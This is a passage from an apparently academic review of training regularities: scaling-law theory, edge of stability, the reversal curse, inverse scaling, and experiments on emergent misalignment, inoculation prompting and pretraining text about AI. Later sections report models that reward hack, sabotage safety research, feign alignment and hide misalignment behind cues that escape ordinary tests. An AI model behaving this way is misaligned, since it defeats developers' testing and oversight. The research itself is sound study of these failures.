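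L − E ∝ D^(−g/(2c)), so b = g/(2c).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured *g* and *c* for two text collections, then compared the predicted exponents with the losses of models they had trained from scratch. For TinyStories, a set of simple AI-written stories, *g* = 0.325 and *c* = 0.88 give *b* = 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, *g* = 0.265 and *c* = 0.94 give *b* = 0.141. The measured curves agreed with both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested, and the researchers did not adjust any constants to improve the fit.

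This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the theory also predicts how the exponent should change with the text. But the prediction doesn't come from the text alone, because counting cannot measure *g* for long contexts. The researchers estimated it from the losses of trained models instead, and different architectures gave similar values. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any clue within reach, which they expect to be false of shallow networks. Their largest data sets made only a few tens of tokens of context useful, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

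### Scaling without power laws in the data

Many theorists have attributed scaling laws to power laws in language, such as the one that relates a word's frequency to its rank. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether such patterns are necessary. They built a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the network nor the sequences contained a power law. A two-layer transformer trained to predict the next point still showed power-law scaling, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. For the data curves, the error of a power-law fit was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential fit.

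So a scaling law does not require power laws in the data. This is less surprising given that predicting this walk amounts to learning a table of probabilities. Estimating that table by counting moves would give an excess loss that falls as 1/D, which is a steeper power law than the transformer's.

The same team then made the task gradually more like language, and the exponent for model size fell as the data became more complex. It was 0.98 for sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of neighbouring word pairs, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for text generated by a two-layer one. The exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5 throughout.

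### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents of current language models are fixed, and that details of data and architecture change only the coefficients. They present this as a hypothesis. Their formula is

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ,

where *m* is the width of the network, *ℓ* is its number of layers and L₀ is the floor. Each exponent has its own proposed mechanism. The one-third comes from the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, whose gradients fade in a particular way as predictions become more confident. The width term comes from storing more concepts than the network has dimensions, so that they interfere with one another. The depth term comes from layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. If width and depth both double, the number of parameters grows about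 eightfold and both penalties halve, which gives an exponent of one-third for model size as well.

Liu and Gore fitted this formula to three families of models (Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer) and found good agreement. But they fixed the exponents in advance in most of these fits, so the agreement shows that those values are compatible with the data but does not rule out others. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They also count both Hoffmann's 0.28 and the later 0.37 as close to one-third, although these two values give quite different long-range forecasts.

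Their proposal conflicts with the derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues. To halve the part of the loss that comes from limited data, a developer would need eight times as much data if *b* is one-third, 42 times if it is 0.185, and 136 times if it is 0.141. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right at different stages of training. Early on, when a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, the exponent would depend on the text. Later, when the predictions are more confident, it would settle at one-third. Researchers could test this by following the same models through both stages on texts with different statistics.

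The random walk results are also inconclusive. They support the idea that scaling can arise without power laws in the data, but their exponents vary, and under the hypothesis they should be the same within a class. Liu and Gore could reply that these walks belong to a different class, because a walker in that network has on average 13 equally likely next steps, so its next step can't be predicted with confidence. Results on ordinary text are harder for them to explain. Barkeshli and colleagues found a size exponent of about 0.35 under standard settings but about 0.5 under maximal update parameterisation, a rule for adjusting initial parameters and learning rates to the width of a network. They call this evidence preliminary, and other settings differed between the two experiments. If it holds up in larger models, a choice made by the trainer can change an exponent.

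### Which changes to the data preserve the law

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, ask the question of invariance directly. They transform the training data and check whether the scaling law survives. If a transformation is reversible, any predictor for the original data corresponds to one for the new data that first undoes the change. The best possible loss is therefore the same, and they argue that the exponents are too. If the transformation destroys information, they expect more data to be necessary and the floor to rise. With ρ for the share of relevant information that survives, their formula is

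L = A/N^a + (B/D^b)ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ,

where ν, κ and μ depend on the kind of transformation.

They tested this on text, images and speech, with four to six model sizes and five or six amounts of data for each curve. Re-encoding the data reversibly left the curves nearly unchanged, while rounding it to coarser values flattened them. They then predicted scaling in two medical settings. The first concerned deaths in hospital, with increasing noise in the patients' records. The second concerned clinical notes, where they started from a law fitted to web text.

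| Prediction task | Information kept (ρ) | Exponent *b*, measured / predicted | Floor, measured / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 0.75 | 0.284 / 0.296 | 2.65 / 2.78 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.50 | 0.244 / 0.251 | 3.78 / 3.78 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.25 | 0.193 / 0.182 | 5.14 / 4.78 |
| Clinical notes | 0.54 | 0.325 / 0.321 | 4.41 / 4.00 |

Han and colleagues claim to recover the exponent to within 3%, but two of the four predictions miss by 4.2% and 5.5%. Their formula still predicts the rise in the floor far better than earlier formulas, in which the floor is constant. A more serious problem is that, for any fixed ρ, their formula leaves *b* unchanged, so it does not by itself explain why the measured exponent falls from 0.284 to 0.193 as noise increases.

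The argument about reversible changes shows that a good predictor exists, but not that training will find it, so a reversible change might still defeat the law. For example, encrypting the text a model reads with a strong cipher and a fixed key is reversible for anyone who has the key. To a model without the key, the text would be close to random noise, and more data would hardly help. The experiments support invariance under the mild re-encodings the team tried, but the theorem does not extend this result to every reversible re-encoding.

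### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns how the sharpness of the loss surface changes during training. Sharpness is the surface's curvature in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step downhill, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Simon and colleagues describe how sharpness typically rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value, a state called the edge of stability.

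A one-dimensional example shows where the number comes from. Let the loss be ½sx², a valley with sharpness *s*. Each step of gradient descent changes *x* to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x.

If η is 0.1, the critical sharpness is 20. At a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies *x* by −0.5, so the parameter settles at the bottom of the valley. At 25, each step multiplies *x* by −1.5, so the parameter jumps from side to side, farther each time. In a real network, the valley changes shape from place to place, and the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions. Sharpness then falls, the oscillations die down, and sharpness gradually rises again.

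The relation still holds when the learning rate, η, is changed. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify images at several learning rates, and each time the sharpness settled near the corresponding 2/η. This is the sort of intervention that Woodward requires. The explanation also indicates why the relation should hold, so the relation is more autonomous than a curve fitted to losses.

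This result holds under narrower conditions than the scaling laws do. The value 2/η applies to full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, whereas developers of language models use small random batches and optimisers that adapt the step size. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have only partly extended the account to such methods. No one can yet explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks. A trainer could presumably keep sharpness from reaching 2/η by stopping early or penalising curvature, but the formula for the stability limit would still be correct.

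### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues take regularities like these as signs of a coming theory, which they call learning mechanics after the branches of physics. They also point to simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, to limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics tractable, and to networks of different designs that learn similar internal representations. They argue that the field has an unusual advantage because experimenters can record every parameter and every step of training, so the obstacle is the complexity of the process rather than lack of access to it.

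The proposed theory would describe aggregate quantities and aim to predict the average case accurately. Classical learning theory sought worst-case bounds, which hold for every model in a class, but neural networks perform much better than those bounds guarantee. Giving up such bounds is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how a typical training run will go, but it is a problem for someone facing an opponent, because the opponent can choose an untypical model. Simon and colleagues hope their theory will support AI safety, but they expect it to fail in handcrafted cases, and a model trained to defeat a regularity is one of these.

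*Quick Paper Review*, a critical blog post about the learning mechanics paper, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a useful or comprehensive one. The reviewer objects that the field has mostly explained phenomena already known. The main exception is the transfer of settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones, for which maximal update parameterisation is the standard example. Even there, the reviewer thinks simple toy models or experiments could have produced the same rules. Learning mechanics is also not aimed at discovering what algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit that network.

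A commenter replied that sophisticated theories of learning have had so much trouble explaining frontier models that the missing explanation probably lies in the data. The reviewer doubted that a theory of data would do better, and noted that researchers had known since 2016 that networks can memorise random labels, from which nothing general can be learned. Cagnetta and colleagues modestly support the commenter's view, since they derived exponents from properties of the text and so predicted a number. Their result does not yet resolve the complaint about practical use.

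### Better data, and the step from loss to ability

The data term in the formula treats all tokens as interchangeable. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, cited by Cagnetta and colleagues, showed in 2022 that careful selection of training data can make the loss fall faster than a power law, both in theory and in practice. The power law is therefore not a strict limit on what more data can achieve, though it may still hold for data collected in the usual way. In Cartwright's terms, selection replaces one nomological machine with another. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, presents scaling laws as an idealised limit whose assumptions also break down when data, model size or computation is tightly constrained.

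Predictions can also fail when people use loss to predict abilities. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, a test counts it only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will pass about 0.1% of the questions. At 80% per token it will pass 11%, and at 95% it will pass 60%. As accuracy per token improves steadily, the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that apparent jumps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared when they replaced exact accuracy with a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. The choice of score can thus create or remove a sudden change, but it does not explain every irregularity. Scores on some tasks fall as models grow, which is called inverse scaling.

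In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that people often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that test loss falls as a power law of the computation used in training. The strong hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They consider the weak version falsifiable but uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss mainly as a sign of ability. The strong version, as usually stated, is not falsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model lacks an expected ability at one size, a defender can always say it will emerge in a larger model.

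The charge is fair when unpredictability is part of the claim. It would not apply to a forecast that specified an ability, a test, a score and a model size, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask researchers to register such predictions before they run their experiments.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that a loss curve that stopped falling would refute the weak hypothesis, but any formula with a floor implies that the curve will eventually flatten. If researchers can choose the floor, *E*, after seeing the results, they can fit almost any flattening. The hypothesis is easy to refute only if they publish the constants first, as in the predicted loss of 2.13 for a model with ten billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of the same kind of text.

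### What it would mean to train against a scaling law

Barkeshli and colleagues define L(N, D) as the lowest loss across all the training settings that researchers try, so a run with a poor learning rate does not refute a scaling law. Refuting one takes a run with a lower loss than the law predicts, and developers have strong commercial reasons to attempt this. Some of their successes have changed the coefficients more than the exponents. Liu and Gore give the example of Muon, a newer optimiser that appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. Data selection can produce larger departures from the law.

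The experiments in this section trained models to lower the loss, not to make forecasts fail, so they provide little evidence about whether scaling laws would hold against someone trying to defeat them. Some ways of making a forecast fail would be easy. A developer who wanted to hide the strength of its next model could publish results for small models trained with an inferior method, then use a better method for the large model. An outsider's extrapolation from the published results would be wrong even if each method followed its own scaling law perfectly. A developer could also train on the test text itself and push the measured loss below *E*, which is a floor only for text that the model has not seen.

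A trainer could also change a model's behaviour while leaving the scaling law intact, which matters more for safety. Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens. Suppose a trainer alters a model so that, at one position in a million, the probability it gives to the expected token drops from 90% to 0.1%. The average loss rises by about 0.000007, whereas the hundredfold increase in computation in the first example lowered it by 0.4. If those positions determine whether the model carries out a dangerous request, its behaviour could change completely while its loss stayed on the predicted curve.

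## Experiments that change training to remove a regularity

Researchers can test whether a regularity depends on some part of training by changing that part and measuring the behaviour again. The behaviour may disappear entirely, become rarer, or stop appearing in the original test but appear under other conditions. If it no longer appears in the original test, researchers have to test other conditions to tell whether it has disappeared entirely.

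Researchers have tried to train away both failures of ability and unwanted dispositions. The experiments on ability date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so they are best treated as historical evidence. Most of the work on dispositions is from 2025 and 2026.

### Improbable answers after training to reason

Next-word training teaches a language model which sequences of words are common, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would be more accurate when the answer is probable text, when the input is probable text, and when the task is common. GPT-4's results agreed with all three predictions. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. When it encoded sentences in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 21% for probable inputs and 11% for improbable ones. It scored 42% on the most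 common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% on a rare version.

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, let researchers look for these effects after a change in training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to solve problems through a chain of reasoning, and a correct solution need not be common text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. These are their results for decoding a cipher.

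| Model | Accuracy, most probable answers | Accuracy, least probable answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 13% | 38 points |
| o1 (preview) | 92% | 47% | 45 points |

Accuracy rose so much that models no longer failed at this cipher most of the time, but improbable answers were still harder. GPT-4 made 1.8 times as many mistakes on the least probable answers as on the most probable ones, and o1 made 6.6 times as many. The same effect appeared in all four tasks that the researchers used to test it.

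How common a task is affected o1 much less. On five pairs of tasks, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. Many of its scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than one that shifts them by 12, and o1 did better on the more common cipher, but only when the answers were not highly probable.

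They also counted the tokens o1 used while reasoning, which can reveal a difference in difficulty even when accuracy is nearly perfect. For acronyms made from the first letters of words, o1 scored 100%. For acronyms made from the second letters, it scored 99.9% but used far more tokens. However, the common and rare versions of three other tasks took almost the same number of tokens.

Training to reason therefore weakened the failures without removing the pattern behind them. McCoy and colleagues would expect this, since o1 had probably also gone through a great deal of next-word training, the supposed cause of the pattern. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training. It covers only one preview model from 2024, so it does not show how large the gap is in the leading models of 2026.

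### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They tested this with invented celebrities, so the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random. Some training sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first, but no celebrity appeared in both groups. A model asked who directed the film could therefore answer only by reversing the fact it had learned.

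Berglund's group found the reversal curse by observation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) later attributed it partly to the training objective. When a model learns to predict each word from the words before it, the sentence about Daphne Barrington trains it to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more ordinary text would not solve the problem even at trillions of tokens, because word frequencies are so uneven that many facts remain rare. They instead trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For example, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", which gives the model practice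 in getting from the film to the name.

Models trained in both directions did better on standard tasks than ordinarily trained models given the same amount of original text. They did far better on tasks that require reversal than ordinarily trained models given the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues say that the method helps to resolve the curse, which is a weaker claim than saying that it removes it.

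The experiment weakened the failure but did not refute the original claim about training. A model trained in both directions has seen the reversed order, so its success does not show that a model can learn "B is A" from "A is B" alone. If anything, the success supports the view that direction matters. Two-way training also gives developers a way to avoid the failure. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) returned to both the reversal curse and two-way training.

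### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize competition collected tasks on which scores fall as models grow. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven of these tasks on larger models. On six of them, scores fell and then rose as models grew. When the researchers put one worked example in the prompt, the curves for all eleven became U-shaped or flat. Adding intermediate reasoning steps turned many of the U-shaped curves into steady improvement.

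Changing the size of the models and then the prompts ended the decline in scores on many of the eleven tasks, even though nobody had trained the models specifically to do better on them. The competition had selected tasks because scores on them fell over the range of model sizes then available, so it may have favoured declines that were partly due to chance or confined to that range.

A proposed mechanism explains some of the reversals. In what *Inverse Scaling* (2023) calls a distractor task, the real question resembles an easier one. A small model can answer neither, a medium-sized model answers the easier question by mistake, and a large model answers the real one, so the score falls and then rises as models get larger. The paper also mentions OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 reversed the decline on another task, but expresses doubt that GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models.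 If it does not, something other than size may have caused the upturn.

Scores can also improve with model size and then get worse. This happened on the competition's test of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model is asked to process. *Inverse Scaling* predicted that this susceptibility would keep growing. Both papers predate the models of 2026, so the declines and upturns measured in 2022 and 2023 are not a safe basis for predicting what current models do.

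### Emergent misalignment and its controls

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to programming requests, with security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to their test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned, and a later model, GPT-4.1, reached about 50%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

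Two control experiments helped to narrow down the cause. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe them:

- In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code.
- In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class on security.

Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same result. The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on programming is not enough to cause the effect. The educational control comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because it holds the assistant's answers fixed and changes only the request. Betley's group suggested that insecure code written on request can be explained without supposing that the assistant has bad intentions.

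Researchers have also produced the effect without code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists further cases, including one in which the reinforcement learning reward had no harmful content. It also cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models trained on different narrow datasets changed internally in almost the same direction. They argue that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the subject of the data.

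This makes emergent misalignment one of the better replicated regularities of disposition. It is a regularity about the effects of training. Fine-tuning on answers of this kind tends to make a model misaligned in general, so an attempt to remove the regularity has to fine-tune on such answers and prevent the misalignment from spreading.

### Changing the reason for an answer

Inoculation prompting keeps the training answers and changes the instructions that come before them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried it on harmless traits, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and kept them in other conversations. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English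 but still often used capitals.

They think this works by reducing what the model has left to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially gives a Spanish reply a probability of 1%. The loss from the choice of language (the negative logarithm of that probability) is about 4.6, so training pushes hard towards Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the loss is about 0.05 and the push almost disappears. The model can then learn to use capitals without becoming more likely to reply in Spanish when nobody asks for it.

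The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, and unpopular preferences in art and music. Training on the unpopular preferences had also produced some misalignment, which is surprising because a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos is not harmful. When the instruction was present in training and absent in testing, misalignment fell to very low levels in all three cases, though not quite to zero, but the models still wrote insecure code.

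A prompt that described the hidden errors in the code prevented most of the misalignment, but a similar prompt that only described a model writing code for users did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model to answer in capitals when called Alice and in Spanish when called Bob. As an inoculation prompt, "You are Bob" then worked about as well at preventing Spanish responses as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing capitals. These comparisons support the idea that an inoculation prompt works through the behaviour it leads the model to produce, but the weaker result for Alice shows that this explanation is incomplete.

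In a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on sycophancy. They trained a small model on conversations in which the user's solution to a mathematics problem was always correct and the assistant praised and confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. It did so less often in testing if it had been instructed during training to treat the user's solution as correct. But changing the first word of one such instruction from "Behave" to "Respond" made that instruction much less effective.

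Across four settings, inoculation prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule failed for a base model that did not follow instructions. None of the prompts drew out any cheating from that model before training, but some still reduced cheating afterwards. Developers can use the rule to discard poor prompts, but it does not guarantee that the remaining ones will work.

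### Misalignment that moved behind a cue

Inoculation and two simpler remedies look much less complete when the test questions resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, or on insecure code first and helpful conversations afterwards. They asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to write the answer inside Python code. After GPT-4.1 was trained on the educational version of the insecure code, they also retested it with questions that mentioned preparing material for a class.

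| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mixture | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code in the mixture | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code in the mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for educational purposes | Near 0 | 7.1% |

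Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same coding instruction, so the cue alone did not cause the problem. Betley's original models already gave more misaligned answers in a programming context, where the rate for GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65%. Mixing in 80% helpful conversations therefore cut the rate on ordinary questions by a factor of at least 50. It cut the rate with a cue by a factor of only about three, if the two programming cues are comparable. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would greatly overestimate the improvement.

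Further training on helpful conversations worked better than mixing, leaving a misaligned answer rate of only 0.41% even with the cue. With the educational wording, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for GPT-4.1. So Betley's control result was correct for the questions asked, but it did not hold for GPT-4.1 when the questions resembled the training data.

An everyday subject can be the cue for misaligned answers. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

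An inoculation prompt can become a cue that brings the suppressed behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which some answers fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, and put "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" before the training examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, most training runs reduced this to 1% or less, though one of the ten failed and the researchers excluded it from later comparisons. Putting the prompt back raised the rate to almost 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that one revived it.

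Two changes made inoculation more robust. When GPT-4.1 trained on false answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning that led to the false answer. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning supplies an innocent explanation, much as the educational requests do.

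These remedies reduced misalignment and moved much of what remained to situations that resemble the training. This is a practical example of Ebtekar's "saferous" behaviour, in which a condition that holds during testing hides the danger. Testers can guess some of the cues that trigger the misalignment if they know the training data, but otherwise they would have to find them among an enormous number of innocent phrases.

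### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Fine-tuning on a file of bad answers is artificial, but reinforcement learning can lead to similar results without one. Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on realistic programming tasks that allowed reward hacking, taken from the training of Anthropic's Claude models. The models learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

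Dubiński and colleagues report that, in that work, telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. They also report that ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent. MacDiarmid's group also rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuned on the result. This version of inoculation did not prevent the misalignment, so the timing of the instruction matters as well as its content.

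In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the basic result with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model five times under each condition, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in unrelated situations, including one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. With an inoculation prompt, the models still cheated but were about as well aligned as models trained on a repaired version of the tasks. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that Satvik Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

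In *Countdown-Code* (2026), inoculation confined cheating to the training prompt. Two small Qwen models cheated almost 100% of the time in training, when the prompt invited it, and almost never once the researchers removed the invitation. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculation instead stopped the cheating from spreading to other kinds of misconduct.

Jose and Stastny mainly asked whether a developer could inoculate a model before training that the developer would not control. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debates and under hostile prompts. But after the same reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had never seen them. The four runs with the documents scored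 between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

All four runs with documents scored higher than all five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 126 times, which is the reported *p* of 0.008. The documents had also made the model somewhat more misaligned on one test before any reinforcement learning.

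A second set of documents, which associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. After learning to cheat, the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. In this case, the old one was the association between cheating and bad character, which the model presumably acquired in pretraining. They tested one model on one set of tasks, and their 200 million tokens of documents were few compared with pretraining, so more documents might override the old association. Still, the model passed every test of the new belief and then behaved as though it had not learned it, so such tests may not reliably predict a model's behaviour.

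### Text about AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining text to test their suspicion that models learn how an AI assistant behaves partly from what people write about AI, a possible case of Hacking's looping effect. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text, another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and well for the other.

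Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not those in questions drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
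| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most persuasive result, since the researchers wrote no synthetic documents for the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Because the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers, a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore compatible with the model having no preference, and scores did not rise on the textbook questions. The lower scores after filtering are better evidence that ordinary text about AI makes misaligned choices more likely.

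All four models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples. But the model with added bad examples also ended up better aligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. In this experiment, then, the pattern that more text about bad AI makes a worse model did not hold after post-training. The result depended on timing, because adding the bad examples near the end of pretraining did cause lasting harm.

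The added good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. Cost limited the team to one training run per model, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance between runs. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting well over a long task. The experiment shows that pretraining text can change a model's choices, but it does not yet allow reliable predictions of how much.

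### Whether the changes lasted

After removing a behaviour, a developer usually keeps training the model for other purposes. Tice's result survived fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and a round of training on preferences, but it was not tested against reinforcement learning for reasoning, which may be the stage that matters most. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarises mixed evidence about that stage. Some improvements from synthetic documents about a model's guiding principles persisted through later reinforcement learning. But Korbak and colleagues found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when models were trained to reason, and that the documents brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

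Unwanted behaviour can also outlast the training meant to remove it, and no result here justifies assuming that a removal is permanent. After safety training, the reward-hacking models no longer showed misalignment in chat tests but kept much of it on agent tasks. Dubiński's models still showed a little misalignment after training on 10,000 helpful conversations. Most of the inoculation experiments measured the model straight after the inoculation training, so they don't show whether a later stage would bring the behaviour back.

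### Whether it helps to know the cause

One might expect a regularity derived from a cause to survive better than one that was only observed. The table summarises the evidence on this from the main cases.

| Regularity | How researchers arrived at it | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable answers are harder | Prediction from the training objective | Added training to reason | Failures weakened, pattern kept |
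| Models do not reverse facts | Observation, with a cause proposed later | Added text in reverse order | Failure weakened |
| Larger models do worse on certain tasks | Observation | Larger models, different prompts | Removed for some tasks |
| Narrow bad answers produce broad misalignment | Observation, with causes proposed later | Stated context, mixture or later training | Weakened and moved behind cues |
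| Text about AI shapes a model's behaviour | Hypothesis about a cause | Kind and amount of text | Good examples worked, bad ones had mixed effects |

The comparison between the first and third rows supports the expectation, but the two regularities were not tested equally hard. Training to reason left next-word prediction in place, so the cause of the difficulty with improbable answers remained. A fair test would change that cause, for instance by training a similar model on text in which the improbable answers had become common. If McCoy's account is right, the gap should then shrink and the regularity would fail.

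Something like this happened with reversed facts. Once researchers had a plausible cause, they knew what to change, and the failure became much less severe. So knowing the cause of a behaviour may make it easier to remove, and does not make it harder. Knowing the cause also helps predict which changes a regularity will survive. In Haavelmo's terms, the relation between the order of the training text and what a model can recall has more autonomy than the failure, because the relation still holds after a developer has used it to reduce the failure.

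Knowing only part of the cause of a behaviour can mislead a developer. From the idea behind inoculation alone, a developer could have predicted that a placebo prompt would fail, but would not have expected a prompt with the opposite meaning to revive the behaviour. Tice's hypothesis correctly predicted the effect of good examples, but after post-training, bad examples had the opposite effect to the one it predicted.

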